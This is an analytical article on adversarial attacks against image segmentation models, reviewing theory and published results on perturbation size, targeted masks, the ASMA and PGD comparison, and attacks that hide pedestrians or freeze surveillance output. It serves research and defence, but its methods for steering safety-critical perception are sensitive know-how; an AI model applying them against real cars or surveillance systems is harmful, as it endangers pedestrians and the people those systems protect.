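With 21 unrelated outputs, the attacker can raise the average loss only about 0.22 times as much as with one. If the outputs have a correlation of $r = 0.1$, that factor rises to 0.38. As the number of outputs $M$ grows, the factor then falls toward $\sqrt{r}$ rather than zero, so going from 21 outputs to two million lowers it only from 0.38 to 0.32.

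The 21 in this example is the number of outputs, not the number of classes. A model with 21 classes and one with two have the same $M$ if they label the same number of pixels, and the number of classes does not appear in the formula.

The choice of target can turn correlation from a help into a hindrance. Suppose a two-class model has an even number of outputs, and the attacker wants half of them to become object and half background. In such a model, a push towards one class is a push away from the other, so the gradients of the second half change sign. Pairs within a half still have correlation $r$, but pairs across the halves have $-r$. Adding these up in the same way gives

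$$\text{vulnerability} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{M}}$$

For 20 outputs with a correlation of 0.9, the value is 0.95 when all of them have to move towards the same class and 0.07 when they have to split between classes. Pixels that respond alike are therefore much harder to move towards different classes than towards the same one. A target mask with large regions of one class should cause less conflict than one that alternates between classes at neighbouring pixels.

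### Testing the theorem

To check the prediction, Mao and colleagues attacked random subsets of the output pixels of a trained DRN model for Cityscapes, averaging the results over 20 random draws. As the subsets grew, the average gradient became shorter and the model kept more of its accuracy under both a one-step attack and PGD. The improvement was fastest when the subsets were small.

They give two reasons for the slowdown. First, under the formula, each added output lowers vulnerability by less than the one before. With unrelated outputs, going from one to four halves the vulnerability, but going from 100 to 103 lowers it by only 1.5%. Second, a few random pixels tend to be far apart and mostly unrelated, whereas a large subset contains many neighbours whose gradients agree.

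This is good evidence that gradients partly cancel, because the model stayed the same and only the number of attacked outputs changed. The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the attacks maximised the ordinary training loss, which gives too much weight to pixels that are already misclassified. This weakens an attack on thousands of pixels but not an attack on a single pixel, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the choice of loss.

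The argument also has gaps. Mao and colleagues justify the zero mean by saying that the model has converged, but convergence concerns gradients with respect to the network's weights, not the image. The theorem is also about the average loss, which isn't the same as the number of wrong pixels. Suppose a two-class model starts by giving the correct class 90% probability at every pixel. Lowering that probability to 0.01% at 1% of the pixels raises the average loss by 0.09. Lowering it to 45% at 10% of the pixels raises the average loss by only 0.07, yet makes the model misclassify ten times as many pixels.

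The proof uses the L2 norm "without loss of generality", but the L-infinity norm can give a different result. If each of $M$ outputs depends on a separate region of the image, an L2 limit forces the attacker to divide a fixed total change among the regions, which reduces the effect on each output by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. An L-infinity limit applies to each colour value separately, so the attacker can make the largest allowed change in every region without reducing the effect on any output. Under L-infinity, the $\sqrt{M}$ reduction returns only if the outputs depend on the same colour values and need them changed in opposite directions.

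In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) retested the wider claim that a model becomes more robust when it learns more tasks, such as estimating depth as well as segmenting. They trained 935 models on combinations of 11 tasks. The claim held for L2 attacks but not reliably for L-infinity attacks, for attack budgets above 4/255 or for larger networks. When they attacked one task in models built on either of two larger networks, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. Each task covers the whole image, so the difference between the L2 and L-infinity results can't be explained by tasks occupying separate regions.

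An attack that works poorly with several losses can even reverse the ranking, making extra tasks look protective. In a model trained only for edge detection, PGD raised the error by 22.6 times its original value. Adding any one of four other tasks reduced the increase to between 12.9 and 19.3 times. Under the stronger APGD attack, the single-task model had the smallest increase, at 82 times, while the four two-task models ranged from 135 to 172 times. Edge detection is the most extreme case in these results.

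Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability of each added task matters more than the number of tasks. In the four combinations they plotted, semantic segmentation seemed to add the most vulnerability. These experiments make it harder to conclude from Mao and colleagues' test on subsets of pixels that more outputs generally make a model safer. They don't contradict the test itself, because they compare differently trained models.

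The number of layers the tasks share also matters. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023) measured how well an attack on one task carried over to the others on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. It reports that as the models shared more of their layers, this transfer grew 23-fold for attacks on segmentation and about threefold for attacks on surface direction. Sharing layers probably raises $r$. The output pixels of a segmentation model share nearly all their layers, so $r$ is unlikely to be close to zero for pixels that see the same part of the image.

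### Two million wrong labels from a tiny change

Earlier experiments seemed to show that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers, and Mao and colleagues presented their theorem as an explanation. Matyasko and colleagues call that belief mistaken and attribute it to weak attacks, but they agree that changing thousands of labels at once is harder than changing one.

Rony and colleagues' 2022 results support them. The table gives the average largest colour change, in units of 1/255, that their attack, ALMA prox, needed on Cityscapes.

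| Model | Any wrong label | Chosen target mask |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.26 | 1.17 |
| FCN with HRNetV2 | 0.41 | 1.12 |
| SegFormer, small | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| SegFormer, medium | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| DeepLabV3, adversarially trained | 1.01 | 3.92 |

The attack made all four ordinary models misclassify 99% of pixels with an average change well below 1/255. The adversarially trained model needed slightly more than 1/255 on average, with a median of 0.81/255, on images of half the height and width. Rony and colleagues contrast their results with 2018 tests by Arnab, Miksik and Torr, in which models kept an mIoU of about 50% at 1/255. ALMA prox reduced DeepLabV3+'s mIoU to 2.1% at 0.55/255.

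Having millions of outputs therefore doesn't make a model safe. Mao and colleagues may still be right that a model with fewer outputs would be easier to attack, since Rony and colleagues didn't vary the number. But even if having many outputs removes most of a model's vulnerability, what remains can still be large. Much of the difficulty also seems to be in finding a small perturbation, since the DAG attack described earlier needed far larger ones.

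The target-mask results are more relevant to attacks that steer several classes. The mask contained six classes: road, pavement, car, building, vegetation and sky. Rony and colleagues made it by taking the most common label at each position in the training images and smoothing the result. The attack matched 99% of this mask with average changes of 0.66/255 to 1.17/255 on the ordinary models, so a tiny perturbation can steer an image's predictions towards several classes at once. However, the mask looks like a typical street, and many pixels probably had the target label before the attack. A mask with unusual shapes or classes could need a much larger change.

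### More classes, more rivals

On Cityscapes, targeted attacks had to change the image 2 to 4.5 times as much to reach the target mask as untargeted attacks did to make the same share of pixels wrong. One possible reason is that, with $K$ classes, a targeted attack needs its chosen class to beat all $K-1$ others, while an untargeted attack needs only one of the $K-1$ wrong classes to beat the correct one.

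Adding classes to a model can make untargeted attacks easier and targeted attacks harder. Suppose a new class is added without changing the existing logits. Every untargeted attack that worked before still works, and the new class may open an easier route. A targeted attack must now also keep the target class's logit above the new class's, so some targeted attacks that used to work may fail.

The road pixel from earlier, with logits of 5.0 for road, 4.6 for pavement and 1.0 for car, shows both effects. Suppose each unit of effort lowers the road logit by 1, raises the car logit by 1 and leaves pavement unchanged. Without the pavement class, car overtakes road after 2 units, whether the attack is untargeted or targeted at car. With pavement included, an untargeted attack needs only 0.4 units, because pavement then has the highest logit. An attack targeted at car needs 3.6 units, because car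 has to overtake pavement too.

There is some theory behind the untargeted half of the argument. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generator, which turns a list of random, normally distributed numbers into a picture. They then prove a minimum share of images that an attacker can push across a class boundary with a change of a given size, however good the classifier is. For $K$ equally common classes, that share is at least

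$$K\left[\Phi(a+s)-\Phi(a)\right], \qquad a=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution and $s$ is the size of the change in the generator's random numbers. For $s=1$, the minimum is 68% with two classes, 92% with 21 and 96% with 150. Experiments on image classifiers in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) point the same way, though Fawzi and colleagues note that an earlier theoretical bound went in the opposite direction.

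The theorem applies to each output pixel separately, since each pixel's label is a function of the whole image. But classes in segmentation are rarely equally common, and when one class dominates, adding many small ones hardly changes the guarantee. If background has a probability of 74%, as its share of Pascal VOC pixels would suggest, and a single object class has the rest, the more general form of the bound gives 59%. Splitting that object class into 20 equal ones raises the bound only to 63%.

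Some wrong classes are also easier to reach than others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats tend to produce the label dog, and attributes this to the similar way the model represents the two animals. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) builds a strong test for classifiers partly by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. If a segmentation model gained 100 classes unrelated to streets, the main rival label for a road pixel would probably still be pavement.

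The counting argument also doesn't account for retraining a model with more classes, which changes all its logits, or for surrounding pixels, which affect how hard it is to change a pixel's prediction. For a single pixel and a fixed model, it predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

Rony and colleagues' results on Pascal VOC show that other factors can outweigh the number of rival classes. Their targeted attack tried to make the model label every pixel as background, and it needed a smaller change than the untargeted attack on all four models. For the adversarially trained model, the average change was 0.54/255 for the targeted attack and 2.17/255 for the untargeted one. This is probably because most pixels were already background and could keep their labels.

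### How many labels can one perturbation control?

An attack on an ordinary 8-bit image can produce at most as many label maps as there are possible altered images. With a budget of 1/255, each colour value can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, which gives 27 possible versions of each pixel. ADE20K models choose among 150 labels per pixel, so there are fewer possible images than label maps, and most conceivable maps are unreachable whatever the model does. This limit doesn't apply to Cityscapes models, which choose among only 19 labels, or to ADE20K models at a budget of 3/255, which allows 343 versions of each pixel.

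Even with enough possible images, the model may not give any of them the desired labels. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) tested whether the same perturbation, added to many different images, could make a classifier assign each one its own randomly chosen class. Segmentation poses a similar problem because one perturbation has to set many labels.

The classifier was a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. Fort used plain cross-entropy and 200 steps, and made the classifier assign every image its chosen class in batches of up to about 160. The perturbations were large compared with the usual 8/255 limit. At higher resolution, he could control more images with smaller colour changes, but the number of images seemed to grow only with the logarithm of the resolution.

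He explains the results with a simple model. Suppose an image has $N$ regions around it in the space of possible images, each belonging to one of $C$ classes at random. A perturbation that lands in some region for each of $n$ images gives all of them the right classes with probability $(1/C)^n$. The attacker can expect to find one that works as long as $N(1/C)^n$ is at least 1, so the largest number of images is

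$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{\log N}{\log C}$$

Controlling 160 images with 1,000 classes would require about $10^{480}$ regions. If the number of regions $N$ stayed the same, going from two classes to 21 would divide the number of labels the attacker could control by 4.4, and going from 21 to 150 would divide it by only another 1.6. But a model trained on more classes may well have more regions, so the formula gives at best a rough idea of how control falls as classes are added.

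Another of Fort's experiments fits the formula for split targets. He took 64 noisy copies of one image and tried to send them to 64 random classes with a single perturbation. When the noise was very small, the copies were nearly identical, and no single perturbation could send them to different classes. They became as easy to control as different images once there was enough noise. Neighbouring output pixels are a bit like the nearly identical copies, because they depend on almost the same part of the picture. The comparison is loose, since a segmentation model has learned to separate neighbours where two objects meet.

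Segmentation also gives the attacker an advantage over Fort's setup, where each image received the whole perturbation and every label therefore depended on every change. If a segmentation model has mostly local connections, the attacker can use one part of the perturbation for the left of the image and another for the right. The limit then applies to each neighbourhood separately, so the attacker can steer more predictions in a larger image.

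To vary the numbers of inputs and outputs more freely, Fort turned to language models later that year. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), he changed the internal numbers that represent the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text and tried to force the model to continue with an exact random sequence. The longest sequence he could force at least half the time followed

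$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of tokens whose internal numbers the attack could change, $f$ is the share of those numbers it used, $n$ is the number of texts one perturbation had to work on, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. Doubling the inputs the attack controlled doubled the length of the sequence. Using one perturbation on twice as many texts halved the length for each, so the total length stayed the same.

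In the Pythia family of language models, an attacker needed about 15 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output controlled, and up to 49 in another model. If a ratio of 20 also held for images, which no one has shown, an attacker who could change all 24 bits of every colour pixel, however visibly, would control about 1.2 bits of output per pixel. Choosing freely among 19 classes takes about 4.2 bits, so the attacker could set fewer than a third of the labels independently.

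Real target masks require far less freedom than that. A mask of 19 strips covers two million pixels, but a few labels and the positions of the boundaries are enough to describe it. This may be why the corner patches from the previous section could make some transformers output most of a chosen map while changing only a small part of the image. When an attack steers several classes, the mask's level of detail and how much it differs from the model's original prediction may matter more than the number of pixels it covers.

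## What happened when the adaptive mask attack went from two classes to 21?

In 2022, Vo and colleagues ran ASMA on models with 21 classes and compared it with targeted PGD. PGD made the models output something close to the target mask, while ASMA left much of the original segmentation in place. They suspected that the larger number of classes caused ASMA's weaker result. ASMA probably did worse than PGD in their test, but the test was very small, one of the reported perturbation sizes is too large to be an ordinary L2 length for one image, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of adding classes.

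### The setup

Both models were versions of DeepLabV3, a segmentation network from 2017. One used ResNet50 to extract image features, and the other used MobileNetV3, a smaller network designed for phones. Vo and colleagues took both models pretrained from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. They give the training data as COCO 2017, a large photo collection, in one place and as Pascal in another. Both are probably right, because PyTorch's standard DeepLabV3 models were trained on COCO photographs labelled with the 21 Pascal VOC classes.

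Each attack tried to make the model output the mask of a different photograph. Vo and colleagues describe the number of images only as "a small batch". Their PGD code drew on a GitHub project, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Semantic Segmentation Networks* by Swaraj-72, which attacks four images together and uses the second one's mask as the target for the rest. Vo and colleagues' example also has its target in the second row, so they may have used four images too. They point out the shapes of a plane and three people in the attacked segmentations, which suggests that the target masks contained only two or three classes, counting background.

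For PGD, they minimised the cross-entropy between the model's output and the target mask $Y_t$:

$$P_n = P_{n-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_P L\big(g(X+P_{n-1}),\,Y_t\big)$$

They set $\alpha = 100$ and allowed each colour value to change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Unlike the PGD step described earlier, this attack's step uses the gradient itself and not its sign, so a large $\alpha$ isn't necessarily a mistake. If the loss is an average over a 520 by 520 image, each pixel's contribution is divided by 270,400, and multiplying by 100 gives it a weight of only about 0.0004.

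The limit of 0.1, which equals 25.5/255 on a 0–1 colour scale, is large for an attack on an undefended model. Rony and colleagues used PGD with cross-entropy to make a similar 21-class model, DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50, label 99% of pixels as background, and they needed a median change of only 0.37/255. Vo and colleagues' limit was 69 times as large, so PGD's success isn't surprising, even though a plane is a harder target than background.

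For ASMA, they used the adaptive mask and the growing step from the 2019 attack, with $\tau = 10^{-5}$ on both models and $\beta$ set to $3\times10^{-6}$ for MobileNetV3 and $10^{-4}$ for ResNet50. They write that the attack minimises both the cross-entropy and the L2 length of the perturbation, but the update they give contains neither term. It raises the scores of the wanted classes at active pixels, with no limit on the total change. They don't report how many steps either attack took.

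### What the scores measure

| Model and attack | IoU | Pixel accuracy | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ASMA | 36.93% | 55.82% | 3,534,895.25 |
| ResNet50, PGD | 15.75% | 55.53% | 5,171.84 |
| MobileNetV3, ASMA | 42.31% | 58.85% | 7,650.44 |
| MobileNetV3, PGD | 14.88% | 53.39% | 5,020.88 |

This IoU measures overlap with the original mask, so a lower score means a bigger change. PGD did much better on both models. The scores can't be compared with ASMA's 97% on glaucoma images, which measured overlap with the target mask.

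The similar pixel accuracies don't mean that the two attacks did equally well, or that each was about half successful. Suppose the original object and a target object of another class each cover 30% of an image, in unrelated positions. About 49% of the pixels are then background in both masks. A perfect attack would leave those pixels unchanged and change the rest, scoring 49% accuracy and an IoU of zero against the original mask. PGD's accuracies of 53% and 56% are close to what a perfect attack might score.

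The two measures together give a rough idea of where the attacks differed. This assumes that Vo and colleagues calculated IoU as in the original ASMA paper, leaving out pixels that are background in both masks. If $b$ is the share of such pixels, $A$ is the pixel accuracy and $I$ is the IoU, then

$$A = b + (1-b)I, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{A-I}{1-I}$$

ASMA seems to have left about three times as much of the original objects in place as PGD did. On ResNet50, PGD's 56% accuracy consists of 47% shared background and 8% object pixels that kept their original label, while ASMA's 56% consists of 30% shared background and 26% such object pixels. On MobileNetV3, the corresponding figures are 45% and 8% for PGD and 29% and 30% for ASMA.

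ASMA also seems to have changed pixels that already had their target label. If PGD came close to the target mask, its shared background is roughly the area that should have stayed background. Within that area, ASMA gave object labels to pixels covering about a sixth of the whole image, although the attack wasn't meant to change them. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over several images as if they came from one, but it suggests that ASMA's perturbation had large side effects.

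The paper doesn't report overlap with the target mask, which is the most useful measure of a targeted attack. The evidence that PGD reached its target and ASMA didn't comes from the example images, in which Vo and colleagues could recognise the target after PGD but not after ASMA. The IoU figures agree with this, but with so few images, one unusual photograph could move an average by many points, and the paper gives no measure of the spread.

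It isn't clear whether the averages include the image that supplied the target. That image needs no change, so its IoU should stay at about 100%. If it were one of four equally weighted images, the average would be at least 25%. Both PGD averages are below 16%, so Vo and colleagues must have left the image out, used a larger batch or calculated IoU in some other way.

### A perturbation too large for the image

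The L2 column has no units, and Vo and colleagues don't give the size of their images. We can still check whether the numbers are possible. A colour image of 520 by 520 pixels, a common size for these models, has 811,200 colour values. If all of them went from 0 to 255, the L2 length of the change would be

$$255\sqrt{811{,}200} \approx 229{,}700$$

ASMA's figure on ResNet50 is 3,534,895, which is 15 times that. An image would have to measure about 8,000 by 8,000 pixels and go from solid black to solid white to change by this amount.

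The PGD figures help narrow down what the column might contain, because no colour value could change by more than 0.1. The table shows the largest possible result for a 520 by 520 image, calculated in four ways. The last row uses standardised colours, which PyTorch's models expect as input. Standardising subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by a standard deviation, which stretches the 0–1 range to about 4.4 units.

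| Possible meaning of "L2" | Limit for PGD | Limit for any valid image | Do the reported figures fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length, colours from 0 to 1 | 90 | 901 | none |
| L2 length, colours from 0 to 255 | 22,967 | 229,670 | all but ASMA on ResNet50 |
| Squared L2 length, colours from 0 to 1 | 8,112 | 811,200 | all but ASMA on ResNet50 |
| Squared L2 length, standardised colours | 8,112 | about 16 million | all |

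The second row applies if PGD's limit of 0.1 is on the 0–1 scale, and the last row applies if it is on the standardised values. Adding up the squared changes over a batch of four wouldn't explain the third row, because the limit on the total would rise only to 3,244,800.

The last row is possible, but it implies a very large perturbation. The typical (root-mean-square) change to a colour value would be 47% of the full colour range, or 24% if the figure in that row is a total over four images. Vo and colleagues describe the visible differences in ASMA's images as slight, which fits neither number.

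Alternatively, ASMA may have pushed colours outside their valid range on ResNet50. Ozbulak and colleagues required every colour to stay between 0 and 1, but the 2022 paper doesn't mention this condition for ASMA. The value of $\beta$ was also 33 times as large on ResNet50 as on MobileNetV3, so the attack's steps may have been far too big. A typing or calculation error would explain the number just as well.

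For these reasons the MobileNetV3 comparison is more trustworthy. ASMA's figure there is 1.5 times PGD's, which makes its perturbation 1.2 times as long if both figures are squared lengths. Whichever reading is right, ASMA made the larger change, provided that Vo and colleagues calculated both figures the same way. A smaller perturbation therefore doesn't explain why ASMA lost.

### Do more classes make the attack sparse?

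Vo and colleagues propose that ASMA draws its gradient from too few pixels when a model has many classes, and that the resulting perturbation is too sparse to work well. They expect the attack to do better with fewer classes and more similar images.

The first part of this doesn't follow from the formula. ASMA makes a separate mask for each class, which may give the impression that 21 classes divide the attack into 21 thin pieces. But each output pixel has only one target label. If $t_i$ is the target label at pixel $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the current prediction, adding up the masks gives

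$$\sum_{c=0}^{M-1} \mathbb{1}_{\{t_i=c\}}\,\mathbb{1}_{\{\hat y_i\neq c\}} = \mathbb{1}_{\{\hat y_i\neq t_i\}}$$

The number of classes, $M$, no longer appears, because a pixel is active whenever its prediction differs from its target, however many other labels the model could have given it. Suppose the model labels 30% of an image as person, and the attacker wants those pixels labeled as background and a separate 20% labeled as plane. Half the pixels are active at the start, whether the model has three classes or 21.

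If anything, finer classes make more pixels active. Merging the 20 object classes into one "object" class would preserve every existing match between a pixel's label and its target, and a pixel labelled person where the target was plane would now match too. Splitting "object" back into 20 classes can therefore create mismatches but can't remove any.

Vo and colleagues' own figures also suggest that many pixels were active. If PGD's output was close to the target, its 53% to 56% accuracy means that the original and target masks disagreed on roughly 45% of pixels. ASMA would then have started with about 120,000 active pixels in a 520 by 520 image. In the 2019 tests on glaucoma images, the adaptive mask raised the average share of matching pixels to 99%, so the attack was still making progress when only a few percent of pixels were active.

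The perturbation also wouldn't necessarily be sparse if few output pixels were active, because each pixel's label depends on a whole neighbourhood of colours. Measuring sparsity requires counting the colour values that ASMA changed, but Vo and colleagues report only the L2 change, which can be the same for a few large changes as for many small ones.

Attacks that ignore pixels once they have the target label can work on models with many classes. Rony and colleagues ran one such attack, a targeted version of DAG, on 21-class Pascal VOC models and 19-class Cityscapes models. They counted an attack as failed if it gave fewer than 99% of pixels their target label, and recorded each failure as a change of 255/255, so the average change limits how many attacks can have failed. For DeepLabV3+ on Pascal VOC, the average was 4.5/255, which means at most 1.8% of attacks failed, compared with at most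 5.1% for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes.

Rony and colleagues' targets, all background or a typical street layout, were easier than those in the 2022 test. But Yuan, Zhang and colleagues also used DAG, which drops finished pixels too, and their corner patches made several transformers with 150 classes output much of a chosen map, including strips unrelated to the scene. Dropping finished pixels therefore can't be the whole reason ASMA failed with 21 classes.

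### Other reasons ASMA might have lost

A more plausible cause is the score that ASMA is designed to raise. PGD with cross-entropy aims to make the target class more likely than the other classes, whereas ASMA does nothing to keep the other classes' scores down if the scores are logits.

Suppose a pixel has logits of 8 for person, 3 for background and 1 for plane, the target class. One change to the image would raise plane by 3 and person by 2, narrowing the gap between them from 7 to 6. Another would raise plane by 2 and lower person by 2, narrowing the gap to 3. The first change scores better under ASMA because it raises the plane score more, while the second scores better under cross-entropy. An attack guided by ASMA can therefore change the image a lot and still leave the original object's label on top, which is what Vo and colleagues seem to have found.

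Probabilities avoid this problem but create another. By the chain rule, the gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla p_t = p_t\,\nabla\log p_t$$

Its length is therefore $p_t$ times that of the cross-entropy gradient. If the model gives plane a probability of 0.001 at some pixel, that pixel's gradient is 1,000 times smaller under ASMA than under cross-entropy. The pixels furthest from their target labels would contribute almost nothing.

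Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2022 one specifies which kind of score the attack used. PyTorch's DeepLabV3 models output logits unless the user adds a softmax, so Vo and colleagues may well have used logits. The version of ASMA in Rony's *Adversarial Library* also takes logits, according to a copy of the library's documentation in the *adv-lib* entry of Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. But that is a separate implementation, so it doesn't show what the 2019 or 2022 code did.

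Both problems can also occur with two classes. Extra classes could make the first one worse, because a pixel pushed off its original label could take more wrong labels, and ASMA does nothing to suppress them. If that happened here, the number of classes did matter, but not for the reason Vo and colleagues gave. They could have tested this by running PGD with ASMA's loss, or ASMA with cross-entropy, but they did neither.

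Step size could also account for much of the gap. ASMA multiplies a raw sum of gradients by $\alpha_n$, so the right constants depend on the network, the image size and the number of active pixels. Vo and colleagues changed the 2019 constants considerably:

| | Step at no overlap with target | Step at full overlap | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozbulak and colleagues, range tried | $10^{-7}$ | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ to $1.01\times10^{-5}$ | 11 to 101 times |
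| Vo and colleagues, MobileNetV3 | $10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | 1.3 times |
| Vo and colleagues, ResNet50 | $10^{-5}$ | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ | 11 times |

On MobileNetV3 the step barely grew, so the attack was close to the fixed-step version of ASMA. On ResNet50 the step could grow to more than ten times the largest one in the 2019 tests. Vo and colleagues write that ASMA converged with these settings, but they don't explain how they chose them or how many others they tried. A poor choice would also hurt ASMA more than PGD, because PGD limits how much each colour value can change, which keeps oversized steps from adding up to a huge perturbation.

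In Rony and colleagues' tests on an adversarially trained Cityscapes model, DAG's success depended heavily on its step size. With a step size of 0.003, it reached the target mask on more than half the images. With a step size of 0.001 and the same model, classes and target, it failed on at least half because it ran out of its 500 iterations.

Vo and colleagues also point to the variety of their images to explain ASMA's weaker results. In the 2019 tests, each target mask came from another image of the same kind, so the attack might only have to move or reshape an optic disc. In 2022 it had to replace the contents of one photograph with the outline of something unrelated. That is surely harder, and could explain why ASMA did worse than in 2019. But PGD had the same images and targets, so their variety can explain why PGD beat ASMA only if ASMA handles such targets less well.

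### Two studies that can't be joined

To measure the effect of going from two classes to 21, one would run the same attack on similar models with different numbers of classes. Ozbulak and colleagues tested only two-class models, and Vo and colleagues tested only 21-class models. Comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because almost everything else differed between the two papers too.

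| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes in the model | 2 | 21 |
| Networks | two U-Nets | DeepLabV3 with two feature extractors |
| Images | eyes and skin lesions | everyday photographs |
| Attacks | 1,000 per dataset | a small batch |
| Target | mask from the same dataset | mask of an unrelated photograph |
| IoU compares the output with | the target mask | the original mask |
| Compared with PGD | no | yes |

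The 2019 tests didn't include PGD, so we can't tell whether it would have beaten ASMA on two-class models too. The 2022 result is modest evidence that targeted PGD is the better choice for the task Vo and colleagues set, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how either attack's performance changes as classes are added.

Nobody seems to have published a replication, although *Adversarial Library* has included ASMA since May 2023. In the first version of their paper, from June 2022, Rony and colleagues remarked that ASMA's L2 changes are large even compared with DAG's. This fits the large perturbations that Vo and colleagues reported, but Rony and colleagues gave no measurements to support the remark.

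## Can an attacker rewrite some classes and leave the rest unchanged?

The 2022 test measured whether PGD and ASMA could replace all the labels of one photograph with those of another. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would change less, for example by removing the pedestrian labels from a street scene and keeping those for the road, cars and buildings. The same perturbation then has to change the labels of the targeted pixels and keep all the others unchanged. In 2017, researchers managed both fairly well on an early network by computing a new perturbation for each image. A single perturbation shared by all images changed more of the labels that were supposed to stay the same. Few studies have tested such selective attacks on recent models.

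### Building a believable target mask

An attacker can borrow the mask of another scene. Its shapes look realistic because they come from a real image, but they don't match what the camera sees. For a camera that doesn't move, Metzen and colleagues suggested using the model's own output from an earlier moment. The attacker saves the label map at time $t_0$ and makes it the target for every later frame of the video:

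$$y^{\text{target}}_{t} = \hat{y}_{t_0} \quad \text{for all } t > t_0$$

A surveillance system under this attack would keep outputting the segmentation map of an empty shop during a burglary. The method doesn't suit a moving car, because the saved map soon stops matching the view.

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, instead edited the model's prediction for each image. If $o$ is the class to remove, the target label at pixel $i$ is

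$$t_i = \begin{cases}\hat{y}_i & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq o\\[2pt] \hat{y}_{n(i)} & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = o\end{cases}$$

where $n(i)$ is the nearest pixel with a label other than $o$. The rule uses the model's prediction because an attacker usually doesn't have the ground truth.

Suppose a strip of eight pixels shows a person standing between a building and a road.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
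|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label | building | building | person | person | person | person | road | road |
| Distance to nearest building pixel | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Distance to nearest road pixel | | | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Target label | building | building | building | building | road | road | road | road |

Removing the one victim class here, person, requires two target classes, building and road, and the new boundary between them runs through the middle of the person. In a full image, distance is measured across both rows and columns. A building pixel two rows up and two columns across is at a squared distance of 8, so it is chosen over a road pixel three rows down, which is at 9.

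Suppose the attacked model labels pixel 4 as car, leaves pixel 5 as person, changes pixel 8 to building and gives the other five their target labels. The attack has then hidden three of the four victim (person) pixels, or 75%, and preserved three of the four others, also 75%. Pixel 4 counts as hidden even though its target wasn't car, because both 2017 papers count a person pixel as hidden if it gets any other label.

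Chen and colleagues found it too slow to look up neighbours' labels by clustering, so they gave each victim pixel the model's second most likely label. This often gives a similar mask, but the second choice for a pedestrian could be rider, which wouldn't hide the person. Using the second choice also makes the attack easier, since it is the wrong label with the smallest logit gap to close.

To insert an object, Chen and colleagues pasted its outline from another source into the predicted label map. To move one, they removed it from its old position and pasted a new outline elsewhere.

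In the Cityscapes attack described earlier, Rony and colleagues set the target at each position to the most common label there in the training images. If a position is road in 60% of the images, car in 25% and pavement in 15%, its target is road, whatever the attacked image shows there. The resulting mask looks like a plausible street without people, because pedestrians are rarely the most common label at any position.

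### Hiding pedestrians in one image

Fischer and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a fully convolutional network with an IoU of 55.5% on Cityscapes. They tried to remove the person label from every pixel that the network had given it in the validation images, which were reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels. They used the targeted form of PGD, with a step size of 1 on the 0–255 colour scale and about 12 steps for a budget of 10. At that budget, the attack changed the labels of over 85% of the person pixels and left over 97% of the other pixels' labels unchanged.

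These percentages refer to areas of very different sizes. If people cover 2% of such an image, there are about 10,500 victim pixels and 514,000 others. Hiding 85% of the victim pixels changes about 8,900 labels, while disturbing 3% of the others changes about 15,400, so an attack with these scores could make more unwanted changes than wanted ones. How noticeable the unwanted changes are depends on where they fall. A patch of sky in the road is more suspicious than a slightly shifted edge between road and pavement.

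Fischer and colleagues also tried keeping only the part of each finished perturbation that lay on the people. In their example image, this still hid most of the person pixels and preserved the background well. It hid fewer person pixels than the full perturbation at small budgets, but the gap narrowed at larger ones. They didn't optimise the perturbation again for the smaller area, so an attack optimised for those pixels would probably do better. The indirect local attacks described earlier instead changed only pixels outside the objects they relabelled.

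### One perturbation for every image

Metzen and colleagues then looked for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that would hide pedestrians in any image. They averaged the gradient over 1,700 training images with pedestrians and tested the result on validation images. The pattern was a square of 512 by 512 pixels repeated across the image, which halved the number of values to learn and helped prevent the pattern from fitting only the training images.

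Pedestrians cover little of most images, so they have little influence on an ordinary average loss. Metzen and colleagues therefore weighted the two groups of pixels:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left[\omega\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{victims}} \ell_i + (1-\omega)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{others}} \ell_i\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy between the model's output at pixel $i$ and that pixel's target label. At $\omega=0.9999$, each victim pixel has 9,999 times the weight of each non-victim pixel. The table gives the results on validation images at a budget of 10. The last column is a calculation for an image in which pedestrians cover 2% of the pixels.

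| Weight $\omega$ | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved | Pedestrians' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 96% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% | 99.5% |

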